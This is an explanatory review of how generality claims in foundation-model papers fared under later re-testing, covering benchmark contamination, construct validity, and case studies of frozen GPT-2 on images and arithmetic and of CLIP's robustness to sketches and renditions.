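# How claims of cross-domain generality in foundation model papers held up under later scrutiny

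## What a claim of generality asserts and how it is re-tested

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained once on broad data and then applied to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term, with the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP as examples, and noted that GPT-3 did passably on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. A generality claim is a paper's statement that a model's ability extends beyond the tasks, fields or data it was trained on. Other researchers have since re-tested a number of these claims with new data, new controls or a new analysis. Some claims survived, but others turned out to be based on artifacts, meaning results produced by the test set-up or the training data rather than by the claimed ability. Re-tests can also be mistaken, so they need the same scrutiny as the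 claims.

Models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge collection of data, much of it from the web, through an exercise whose answers come with the data. A language model predicts the next word of a text, while CLIP matches captions to images. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A zero-shot test skips fine-tuning. The tester describes the task in words, and the model has to do it without worked examples. A few-shot test includes a few examples in the prompt. Both terms describe only the test, so a result can be called zero-shot even if the pretraining data contained thousands of worked examples of the task. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, suspect that this happened with many published results, because the models they examined did better on datasets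 released before the models' training data was collected than on datasets released afterward.

Most of the evidence for generality claims comes from benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues) defines a benchmark as a dataset and scoring rule that a research community has adopted as a shared way of comparing methods. The score stands in for something that can't be measured directly. For example, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how GSM8K tests multi-step mathematical reasoning with school arithmetic word problems, scored by exact match with the right answer. Psychologists call the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it stands in for its construct validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity and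 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Three claims that papers run together

Suppose that a company trains a language model on web pages and announces that the model can read railway timetables, a job for which nobody built it. The announcement could mean any of three things:

1. Breadth: the model scores well on many tasks, timetables among them.
2. Novelty: the model does well on timetables although its training data contained nothing like them.
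3. Transfer: training in some other field, say computer code, made the model better at timetables.

Breadth is the easiest to define. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, equate generality with expected performance. A model gets a score between 0 and 1 on each task in a range, and its generality is its average score over tasks drawn from a probability distribution Q over that range. The definition doesn't depend on where the skill came from, so a model that had trained on every task in the range would still be broad. A breadth claim therefore needs a fair sample of the tasks it covers, which is difficult because somebody has to choose Q. Raji and colleagues object that the tasks in supposedly general benchmarks are whatever was available, and that no finite, specific collection can represent "language understanding" as such. Bean and colleagues found that only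 17.1% of the benchmarks they examined drew items at random from a defined space of tasks. An average can also hide failures on particular tasks. A model that scores 0.9 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth has the same mean, 0.81, as one that scores 0.81 on all ten, but only the second is safe to give an unfamiliar job. Dhar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report how success declines as tasks get harder, as well as the mean.

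Most readers take "generality" to mean that a model can handle novel tasks, and checking this requires knowledge of the training data. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a high score alone is not enough. When a person plays chess well, we may infer a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing chess. We cannot infer the same of a machine, because developers with unlimited training data can give it as much skill at a task as they like. Adding more tasks does not help if the developers know all of them in advance. Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers, but papers seldom apply the second, stricter standard. For decades, researchers required only that test items differ from training items, which they ensured by splitting a single collection at random. Hupkes, Giulianelli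 and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, report that scores on GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year, while other studies showed that models with top scores did worse when the genre or topic of the text changed. They add that outsiders often cannot check novelty for the largest models, since the training data is not public.

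Some papers distinguish between handling new datasets and learning new tasks. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used "zero-shot" for datasets on which CLIP had not trained. They treated these datasets as a proxy for unseen tasks but conceded that the proxy is often poor. A dataset of house numbers from street photographs tests the task of transcribing street numbers. But many popular image datasets correspond to no particular task, and a good score on one of those is evidence that the model works on a different kind of image, which is a weaker result than learning a new task.

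A claim of transfer is causal, so no number of scores from a single model can establish it. Testing whether training on code helps a model read timetables requires comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on code. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the general point that a causal claim has to meet causal standards, and that generic evidence of robustness is no substitute. Such controlled comparisons between models used to be more central to the field. Hupkes and colleagues describe how pretraining one large model and then adapting it shifted attention from whether learning one task benefits another to how well a generally trained model adapts to each.

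A fair objection is that novelty may not matter if developers can bring every common task into the training data, since users get the right answer either way. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) answers that developers should then say openly that they have done this, and that even very good interpolation between familiar cases may not be equivalent to handling unfamiliar ones. This answer seems right, at least for anyone who wants to know what a model will do with a task that nobody thought to include.

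### How training data can spoil a test

The timetable model has to be tested on a benchmark. One benchmark question lists six trains from Harwick to Dunmore, and the model has to pick the last one that arrives before noon, which is the 10:42.

Sample contamination means that the training data contains the test item or a near copy. For example, someone might post the Harwick question and its answer on a forum that is later included in the pretraining data. The model could then produce "10:42" without reading the table, so its score on that item would not be evidence for any of the three claims.

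Domain contamination is subtler, because the Harwick question appears nowhere in the training data but forty thousand other railway timetables do. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for images and stresses that removing duplicates of test items leaves other material in the same style in the training data. Domain contamination doesn't undermine the breadth claim, since the model may still read timetables well, but it does invalidate the novelty claim.

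In soft contamination, the training data contains a paraphrase or close equivalent of the test item. For example, it might include a travel page that contains a question about the latest ferry that docks before midday, with sailing times that follow the same pattern as the train times in the test item. The two share almost no words, so a search for matching strings would miss the overlap. Spiesberger and colleagues count two items as equivalent if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They give a real example from MBPP, a set of short programming problems, in which the test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list and the training data contains a differently written function that does the same job. They also describe "shallow generalization", in which training on such equivalents raises scores on the rest of the benchmark (here, the whole timetable test) but not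 on related benchmarks.

The remaining case, test-task training, involves no timetables. The developers add thousands of exercises in which the model looks up a fact in a table of football results or postage rates and picks one of four answers, the same format as the timetable benchmark. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) write that this is "not a malpractice". It can be unintentional, as when a developer chooses the pretraining mixture that gives better benchmark scores. But it distorts comparisons, because a model with this training will beat one without it for reasons unrelated to the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. They recommend fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing any of them. The amount of training also matters. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov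 and colleagues, 2026), a model that has trained on three arithmetic questions of a given style may have to reason its way through the fourth, but after ten thousand it may need only pattern completion to answer the next one.

The borders between these categories are blurry. A ferry schedule is arguably in the same domain as a railway timetable, and a large enough set of practice questions will contain some that happen to be equivalent to test items.

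### What the main checks can rule out

A held-out domain is a whole kind of data or task that experimenters keep out of training so that it can serve as a test. For the timetable model, this means deleting every timetable from the collection, training a new model from scratch on the remainder, and testing that one. This is the most direct check on a novelty claim, and a thorough deletion also removes sample contamination and most soft contamination. However, Hupkes and colleagues note that there is no precise definition of a domain, so someone must decide whether cinema listings count as timetables. Any timetables the filter misses inflate the new model's scores. A filter that deletes too much lowers scores by shrinking the training data, unless the comparison model trains on an equally reduced collection. Training from scratch is also expensive, so researchers usually re-test a smaller relative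 of the original. If the new model fails, the original can still read timetables, but it probably owes that skill to the timetables in its training data.

Contamination checks leave the model as it is and look for overlap between test and training data, either by searching the training data or by looking for signs of memorisation in the scores. A search requires access to the training data and can rule out only the kind of overlap it looks for. Word matching, for example, can miss the same material in different words. A search also misses a route that *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, includes in its survey of contamination. Developers who score successive versions of a model on the same test set let information about the test into the model, even if no test item enters the training data. When a search does find overlap, the model may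 still have been able to answer equally well without it. A counterfactual variant can test this by changing a test item so that the same rule applies but a memorised answer is wrong. For example, if the answer to a timetable question is the 10:42, making that journey an hour longer could change the right answer to the 9:55. A model that still answers "10:42" is relying on memorisation, provided that the altered question is no harder than the original. Critics have to show that it is no harder, and they do not always do so.

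An ablation removes or changes one component to see whether the result depends on it. The natural way to check a transfer claim is to replace the code in the training data with an equal quantity of other text and see whether the timetable score falls. If it does, code helped, though perhaps only because the code files were full of tables. Researchers can also ablate the test by hiding the timetable, leaving the question, and counting how often the model still picks the right train. If the count is high, the benchmark does not require reading a timetable, and it remains unknown whether the model could read one if it had to.

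Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a less resource-intensive supplement, which is to report a second benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. If the model improves on the main benchmark but not on the second, that suggests shallow generalization. They also caution that their findings suggest benchmark gains are confounded, "not that they are illusory".

### Verdicts and the choice of cases

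Each of the eight cases ends in one of four verdicts. A claim held up if later tests with suitable controls found the same ability in the same model, and held up in part if they found it over a narrower range than the paper stated. The result was an artifact if the set-up or the training data explains it. The fourth verdict is that the claim failed for the model tested but later became true of newer models. Each verdict applies to a single claim rather than a whole paper, since a paper can be right about breadth and wrong about transfer.

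The last verdict does not mean the original claim was right. A paper's claim concerns a particular model and rests on particular evidence. A newer model differs in size, data and training method, and it may succeed precisely because developers have since added the missing kind of data. The paper may deserve credit for a good guess about where the technology was heading, but its experiment did not support that forecast. Likewise, a critic who showed that a certain model lacked an ability is still right after a newer model gains it, but a critic who concluded that no model of that type could ever have it was wrong.

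Each case had to meet three conditions. The claim had to be a headline claim, at least one re-test had to have a published design, and later evidence had to be available to judge that re-test. The cases cover a language model reused almost unchanged on images and arithmetic, CLIP on images in unfamiliar styles, generalist agents outside their training, abilities said to appear suddenly as models grow, analogy problems in invented alphabets, school arithmetic, questions about images that models answered without the image, and how reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on mathematics affects performance in other subjects.

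These disputes are famous, so they are not a random sample of papers. People re-test a claim because it is striking or because they doubt it, and a re-test that overturns a claim attracts more readers than one that confirms it. Dull claims, true or false, mostly went unexamined. The conditions also skew the sample towards older models and models open enough to inspect. Spiesberger and colleagues, who searched Olmo 3's training data, note that they could find its contamination only because its makers had published the data, and that it would be unfair to assume closed models are cleaner. The proportion of the eight claims that failed is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often such claims fail in general.

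## A language model reused almost unchanged on images and arithmetic

*Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021), published in March 2021 by four researchers from Berkeley, Facebook and Google, reported that GPT-2 could classify photographs about as accurately as a network trained on them from scratch. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019 after training it only on text, and the researchers left more than 99.9% of its weights unchanged. They claimed that a frozen language model matches a fully trained one and that pretraining on language helps with other kinds of data. Other researchers overturned the claim about freezing within the year, but the claim about language pretraining has lasted in a reduced form.

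### What changed in GPT-2 and what stayed frozen

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that reads a sequence of tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In the smallest version, each list has 768 numbers and passes through twelve blocks. Each block has a self-attention layer, which lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward layer, which processes each token separately. These layers hold most of that version's 124 million weights. The smaller parts include positional embeddings, which mark each token's position in the sequence, and layer norm, which rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range.

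One of the test tasks was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To reuse GPT-2 on it, Lu and colleagues took four steps:

1. They cut each photograph into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and treated the patches as tokens.
2. They replaced the layer that reads words with a new linear layer that turns a patch into 768 numbers, and the layer that predicts the next word with one that picks a class from the last token.
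3. They froze every self-attention and feedforward layer, so that training could not change them.
4. They trained the new input and output layers, the positional embeddings, and the scale and shift settings of layer norm.

The trained parts contain about 107,000 weights, or 0.086% of the model. A good score was interesting because the new input and output layers handle one token at a time, so any comparison between different parts of a photograph has to happen in attention layers that learned only from text.

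The other six tasks were just as unlike prose. In Bit Memory, the model sees five 1,000-bit strings and then has to restore one of them from a copy with about half its bits missing. In Bit XOR, it marks the positions where two five-bit strings differ. ListOps consists of nested operations on digits, such as MAX(4, 3, MIN(2, 3), 1, 0), which equals 4. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 LRA, from the Long Range Arena benchmark collection, presents the CIFAR-10 photographs in greyscale, one pixel at a time. In remote homology, the model predicts which of 1,195 fold types a protein belongs to from its amino acid sequence.

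The main results below are percentages of test items correct. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step.

| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Fully trained transformer | Fully trained LSTM | Origin of the transformer figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit Memory | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | Own run, 12 layers |
| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 50.1 | Own run, 12 layers |
| ListOps | 38.4 | 38 | 17.1 | Earlier publication, 3 layers |
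| MNIST | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 | Own run |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 (36 layers) | 70.3 | 73.6 | Own run, 3 layers |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | 38.6 | 42 | 11.7 | Earlier publication, 3 layers |
| Remote homology | 12.7 | 9 | 12 | Earlier publication, 12 narrower layers |

Lu and colleagues concluded that the frozen model performed comparably to full training on all seven tasks. But the last column shows that the fully trained model used for comparison differed from row to row. On CIFAR-10, a 36-layer frozen model was compared with a three-layer fully trained one. The 12-layer frozen model scored 68.2%, below the three-layer model's 70.3%.

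Lu and colleagues disclosed all of this. They used whichever transformer size trained stably, because full 12-layer models tended to diverge or overfit on such small datasets. They could also argue that the comparison disadvantaged their frozen model, which they had tuned only on the protein task, while Long Range Arena used extensively tuned transformers.

In a side experiment, Lu and colleagues unfroze all of GPT-2 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 32.9%. When they unfroze only the feedforward layers and the last attention layer, it rose to 80.0%. Since the network did well with many of its weights free, the drop with all of them free was probably due to a problem with the training settings. Lu and colleagues had kept those settings unchanged and noted that this was "suboptimal".

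### The re-test with tuned learning rates

The faulty setting was the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in one training step. Training is slow if the rate is too low, but if it is too high, the weights overshoot and the model may never recover. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every transformer they trained, except on the protein task, where they found 0.0001 worked better.

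Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the seven tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They left out the bit tasks, which the transformers had already solved perfectly, and the protein task, which the released code did not support. For the main comparison they used the 12-layer GPT-2, with either pretrained or random weights, and either froze its main layers or trained the whole model. On three of the tasks they also tested DistilGPT2, a smaller, six-layer version. They used a separate validation set, rather than the test set, to choose the learning rate and when to stop training. They ran every combination with three random seeds, whereas Lu and colleagues appear to have run each of theirs once.

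Rothermel and colleagues also found that the ListOps task was broken. Its sequences run from 500 to 2,000 tokens, but the code cut them off at 512, so the model never received the end of the longer ones. The code also dropped the closing brackets. MAX(1, MIN(5, 2), 3) equals 3, but without closing brackets the last 3 could belong to MIN, which would make the answer 2. Neither model could therefore have solved the task properly in the original comparison, where they tied at 38%. Rothermel and colleagues fixed both faults, so their ListOps scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

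Their results, again in percent correct, with standard errors over the three seeds:

| Task | Frozen, random weights | Frozen, pretrained | All trained, random start | All trained, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 56.3 ± 0.9 |
| MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 99.0 ± 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8 ± 0.2 | 66.3 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 77.7 ± 0.1 |
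| CIFAR-10 LRA | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 54.7 ± 1.4 | 62.0 ± 0.7 | 67.8 ± 0.3 |

Training from scratch beats the frozen pretrained model on every task, by 11.5 points on both ListOps and CIFAR-10. Even the original paper's 36-layer frozen model scored 72.1% on CIFAR-10, below the 77.8% that a 12-layer network reached from scratch. The frozen model also fits its training data poorly, correctly classifying 67.8% of the CIFAR-10 training images by the end of training, compared with 98.7% for the pretrained model when all its weights were trained.

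The curves of accuracy against learning rate explain the reversal. For the fully trainable models, a rate of 0.001 lies just before a steep drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10 LRA, according to Rothermel and colleagues, any lower rate would have reversed the original ranking. On ListOps, each rate they tried between 0.00001 and 0.001 put the four variants in a different order, so a researcher who tested only one rate in that range would have reached a conclusion that depended on that choice.

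A rough calculation suggests why the frozen model tolerated the higher rate. Both teams used Adam, a training algorithm that moves each trainable weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, so a step across N trainable weights has a length of about η√N. Full training updates 124 million weights and frozen training about 107,000, so at the same learning rate, full training takes steps about √(124,000,000 / 107,000) ≈ 34 times as long. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* addresses a similar problem in LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, where the best learning rate changes with the add-on's size.

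Using one learning rate for every model amounts to unequal tuning if the rate suits one model and not its rival. This can happen unintentionally, because researchers naturally choose settings that work for their own method and then reuse them for the baseline, the model that the method has to beat. Rothermel and colleagues cite a precedent from 2018, when Melis, Dyer and Blunsom found that plain LSTMs matched newer, more elaborate recurrent networks once all of them were carefully tuned.

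The fixed learning rate cannot fully explain the results on ListOps and CIFAR-10 LRA, where the baselines came from other people's tuned models. On CIFAR-10 LRA, the published three-layer transformer scored 42%, about 20 points below the 12-layer one that Rothermel and colleagues trained. The fixed rate probably misled Lu and colleagues indirectly, because their own 12-layer transformers trained badly and so gave them no reason to suspect that the published figure was low.

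This report classifies the match between freezing and full training as an artifact. The re-test covers only four tasks and one family of models, but these gaps do little to help the original claim. The protein result is an exception because nobody corrected it, but it is still weak evidence. Lu and colleagues adjusted the frozen model's learning rate for that task, the rival transformer was smaller, and an ordinary LSTM came within a point of the frozen model.

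### The authors' later version

Lu and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. The conference version of their paper, *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Grover and colleagues, 2022), does not cite the re-test and still reports "comparable performance" on all seven tasks. It states that the fully trained models used the same learning rate as the frozen one, and that each accuracy comes from a single seed. It adds that the team chose which parts to train in order to highlight what the language model already contained, "and not for performance purposes".

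That last point is a reasonable defence of the experiment, though not of its headline. To show that layers trained on text contain something useful for images, the frozen model has to beat the same frozen network with random weights, but it doesn't have to match full training. Lu and colleagues had also run that comparison, with matched sizes and identical frozen parts, and the re-test confirmed its result.

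### Where the claim about language pretraining stands

With the main layers frozen, pretrained weights beat random ones on all four re-tested tasks, by 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 LRA and by half a point on MNIST. Part of this advantage may have little to do with what the model learned from language. Lu and colleagues tested random weights that matched the average and spread of GPT-2's weights in each layer. On MNIST these scored 97.2%, compared with 98.0% for the pretrained weights and 91.7% for ordinary random ones. But on CIFAR-10 they scored 56.5%, worse than ordinary random weights, so the scale of the weights does not explain the whole advantage.

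The bit tasks are less informative because a frozen random transformer also solved Bit XOR perfectly. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes random networks that perform arithmetic and recall tasks when only their embedding layers are trained.

Pretraining helps less consistently when the whole model is trained. It adds 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 LRA according to the table (Rothermel and colleagues write 4.8 in their text) and 0.3 on MNIST, but makes no clear difference to final accuracy on ListOps or CIFAR-10. It often speeds up training, although the randomly initialized network was faster on ListOps. On CIFAR-10 LRA, the pretrained network took 53,000 steps to reach the frozen model's best score, while the randomly initialized one took 180,000.

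*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers turned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, into a time-series forecaster by sorting numerical values into 1,024 bins and using the bins as tokens. A randomly initialized network with all its weights trainable needed 6.8 times as many training steps to match the pretrained model when all of that model's weights were also trainable, and 2.3 times as many when its main layers were frozen. Freezing therefore kept only part of the head start. The random networks eventually became competitive. The researchers used only one model and one collection of data, and they cite some earlier studies that found little benefit from language pretraining in forecasting and others that found strong gains where data was scarce or unlike the training data.

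They also offer the explanation that text and time series share patterns such as repetition and trend. They fed Wikipedia text through the frozen model and fitted a single linear map that turned its internal states into curves. The curves resembled 686 different real time series, compared with 54 when the model's weights were random. Forecasts of real series made from such curves had an average error 16% lower than repeating the last value, but they were more accurate in only 37% of cases. The shared structure seems to be real, but it is of limited use for forecasting before further training.

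The largest recent gains on images should be discounted somewhat. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, compared models pretrained on language with models started from random weights on three image collections. Pretraining raised GPT-2's test accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 points, and that of Llama 3.2-1B, a larger language model, by 3.7 to 15.4. But their standard set-up used a single learning rate, again 0.001, and they tried other rates only when testing a different training method. Trained from scratch, Llama reached only 79.7% on CIFAR-10, below the smaller GPT-2's 86.0%, so a good part of its 9.7-point gain there may reflect a weak baseline. GPT-2's modest gains are more believable, and closer to what the 2021 re-test found.

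*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) takes a different approach to the same question, describing models trained from scratch on text and images together. Their visual understanding improved steadily as the share of language data rose from 0% to 80%. Because the amount of visual data stayed fixed, adding language also meant more training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain another kind of data would have brought.

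The benefit of pretraining may not be specific to language. In the original experiments, a frozen transformer pretrained only on the Bit Memory task reached 97.8% on MNIST, almost matching one pretrained on language, but on CIFAR-10 it scored only a point higher than one with random weights. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites newer results in which pretraining on artificial formal languages improved image models and pretraining on music improved language models. The claim that language pretraining helps with other kinds of data has therefore held up in part. Its most reliable benefit is shorter training. The gain in final accuracy depends on the task, and some of that gain may come from training on any structured sequence.

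## CLIP and images in unfamiliar styles

CLIP, which OpenAI published in February 2021, recognized objects in sketches, paintings and oddly framed photographs much better than earlier image models did. Many researchers concluded that it could handle kinds of images it had never trained on. CLIP's scores were sound, unlike those of the frozen GPT-2, which had looked good only against weak baselines, but researchers disputed whether its training data explained them. It took until 2024 for a research group to filter drawings and paintings out of a training set, train CLIP on the tens of millions of photographs that remained, and test how well it recognized the excluded kinds of images.

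### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. The similarity between a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Radford and colleagues trained both encoders on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Each training step uses a large batch of pairs, and for every image CLIP has to pick out the right caption from all the captions in the batch. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

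−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. A second loss does the same in the other direction, from captions to images.

To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a zebra" or "a photo of a horse", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the picture. If the similarities are 0.30 for the zebra, 0.27 for the horse and 0.20 for a violin, and τ is 0.01, the fraction above gives the zebra a probability of about 95%. To add a class, the user just writes another caption. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Using this method, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier,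 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

### The robustness claim

Researchers have built several test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but change the images. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process with new photographs. ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles and against random backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier model misclassified. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains art and other depictions of 200 of the classes.

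Models trained on ImageNet do worse on all of these tests. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most of them lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP shrank the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and such tests by up to 75%.

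A plain comparison of scores can mislead here, because a model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on sketches too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced effective robustness, which is the accuracy a model has beyond what its ImageNet score predicts. The researchers plotted the scores of standard models on both tests and fitted a curve β through them. For a new model f, effective robustness is

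ρ(f) = (accuracy of f on the changed test) − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet).

Suppose that standard models that score 70% on ImageNet typically score 30% on sketches, and those that score 80% typically score 40%. A new model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 40% on sketches has an effective robustness of 0, because its sketch score is typical for its ImageNet score. A model that scores 70% on ImageNet and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 15 points, although its ImageNet score is lower.

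Mixing a model's answers with random guesses can raise its effective robustness while making it less accurate overall, because random guessing is no less accurate on sketches than on photographs. The 2020 paper therefore pairs effective robustness with relative robustness, which is how much a new technique changes accuracy on the altered test.

Radford and colleagues also checked for sample contamination by searching CLIP's training data for near copies of the images in 35 test datasets and measuring how much the copies raised its scores. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%, and the largest gain was 0.6 points. With so few copies, the gain could hardly have been much larger. If 3% of a test consists of copies, and CLIP would otherwise have missed half of them, memorising them all adds only 1.5 points. Copying at that rate would explain little of CLIP's advantage on sketches, which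 runs to tens of points.

Radford and colleagues were more cautious about truly unfamiliar images than many of their readers. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its training data contained almost nothing similar. Frozen GPT-2 reached 98% on the same digits after some training on them. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that CLIP does little to solve the general problem of brittle models and depends on training data so varied that few images are new to it.

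### Tracing the robustness to the data

CLIP differed from ImageNet models in several ways at once, so researchers could not tell from its scores what had made it robust. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions used in training, the captions used for classification, and the contrastive loss (the rule that pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart).

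Earlier studies had ruled out dataset size as the explanation, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues tested the effect of training on captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far less than OpenAI's CLIP. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model trained on captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and a difference would be hard to detect at such low accuracy.

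Their second experiment is more convincing. It used about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, and CLIP does become robust when trained on them. For comparison, they took a network pretrained on the same photographs without captions and fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the altered tests, while CLIP scored 37.9% and 19.9%. So a model that makes almost no use of language can be nearly as robust as CLIP when trained on the same images.

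Changing the classification captions did not increase effective robustness either, except by lowering overall accuracy. Models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the kinds of images in its training set. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers collect varied images without labelling them. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) later found CLIP consistently more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures of images, so language may also contribute.

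However, "varied images" could mean that CLIP learned from varied photographs what a zebra looks like in any form, or simply that it trained on many zebra sketches.

### Removing the images closest to the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* Because OpenAI had kept CLIP's training data private, they used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scores 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 42.3% for OpenAI's model of the same design. LAION-400M contained near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's own training set contained near copies of only 0.04%. Similarity to the training data clearly mattered, since CLIP recognized 35% of the test sketches with no close counterpart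 there and up to 69% of those with duplicates.

But ImageNet-trained models also have some training images that resemble the test sketches. For a fair comparison, CLIP's training data should be no closer to the test than ImageNet is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues achieved this by similarity-gap pruning:

1. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set and noted its similarity, measured as the cosine between the two images' lists from a CLIP image encoder.
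2. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that.
3. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained and tested it on the sketches.

To save computing time, the researchers started from a version of LAION with duplicates and near duplicates removed, about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training images. Pruning the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. When they pruned against ImageNet-R instead, accuracy on that test fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. The model pruned against the sketches still scored 68.3% on ImageNet. An ImageNet-trained model with that score would get about 14% of the sketches right, so the pruned model's effective robustness, the difference between their accuracies on the sketches, was about 31 points.

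This rules out near copies as the main explanation. It does not show that CLIP can recognize objects in a style it has never seen, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that. They had left sketches of other animals and objects in the training data. They also thought a fair test on an unseen style was infeasible because nobody could say exactly what counts as a given style, such as whether a tattoo is a sketch.

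In a hypothetical example of what remains after pruning, the test image is a sketch of a zebra, and the closest ImageNet picture is a photograph of a zebra with a similarity of 0.60 to the sketch.

| Image in the training data | Similarity to the test sketch | After similarity pruning | After removing all drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sketch, on a poster shop's page | 0.98 | Gone | Gone |
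| Another artist's sketch of a zebra | 0.75 | Gone | Gone |
| Sketch of a giraffe | 0.50 | Still there | Gone |
| Photograph of a zebra | 0.55 | Still there | Still there |

The poster is sample contamination. The other two sketches are domain contamination, and pruning removes only the one that closely resembles the test image. The pruned model can still learn from the giraffe sketch how artists reduce an animal to outlines, and from the photograph what a zebra looks like. If it then recognizes the zebra sketch, it has combined a familiar style with a familiar animal, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than coping with an unfamiliar style.

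### Removing the drawings altogether

A year later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues returned to the problem they had put aside and adopted a working rule, based on texture, for separating natural images from renditions. They counted images that preserve fine texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, as renditions. They classed images that mix the two, or fit neither, as ambiguous. One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images by this rule. Two others later relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label agreed with the original on 93%.

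They trained classifiers on these labels to sort the whole collection. Because a few stray drawings could spoil the experiment, they accepted an image as natural only when the classifier's confidence was very high. At that threshold, 98% of the validation images it labeled natural were correct, but it also rejected more than half of the genuine photographs.

The classifiers first showed the weakness of the 2023 experiment. At least 6.4% of the images left after pruning against all the tests, or more than 11 million, were renditions. By the same strict standard, renditions make up at least 0.4% of the ImageNet training set.

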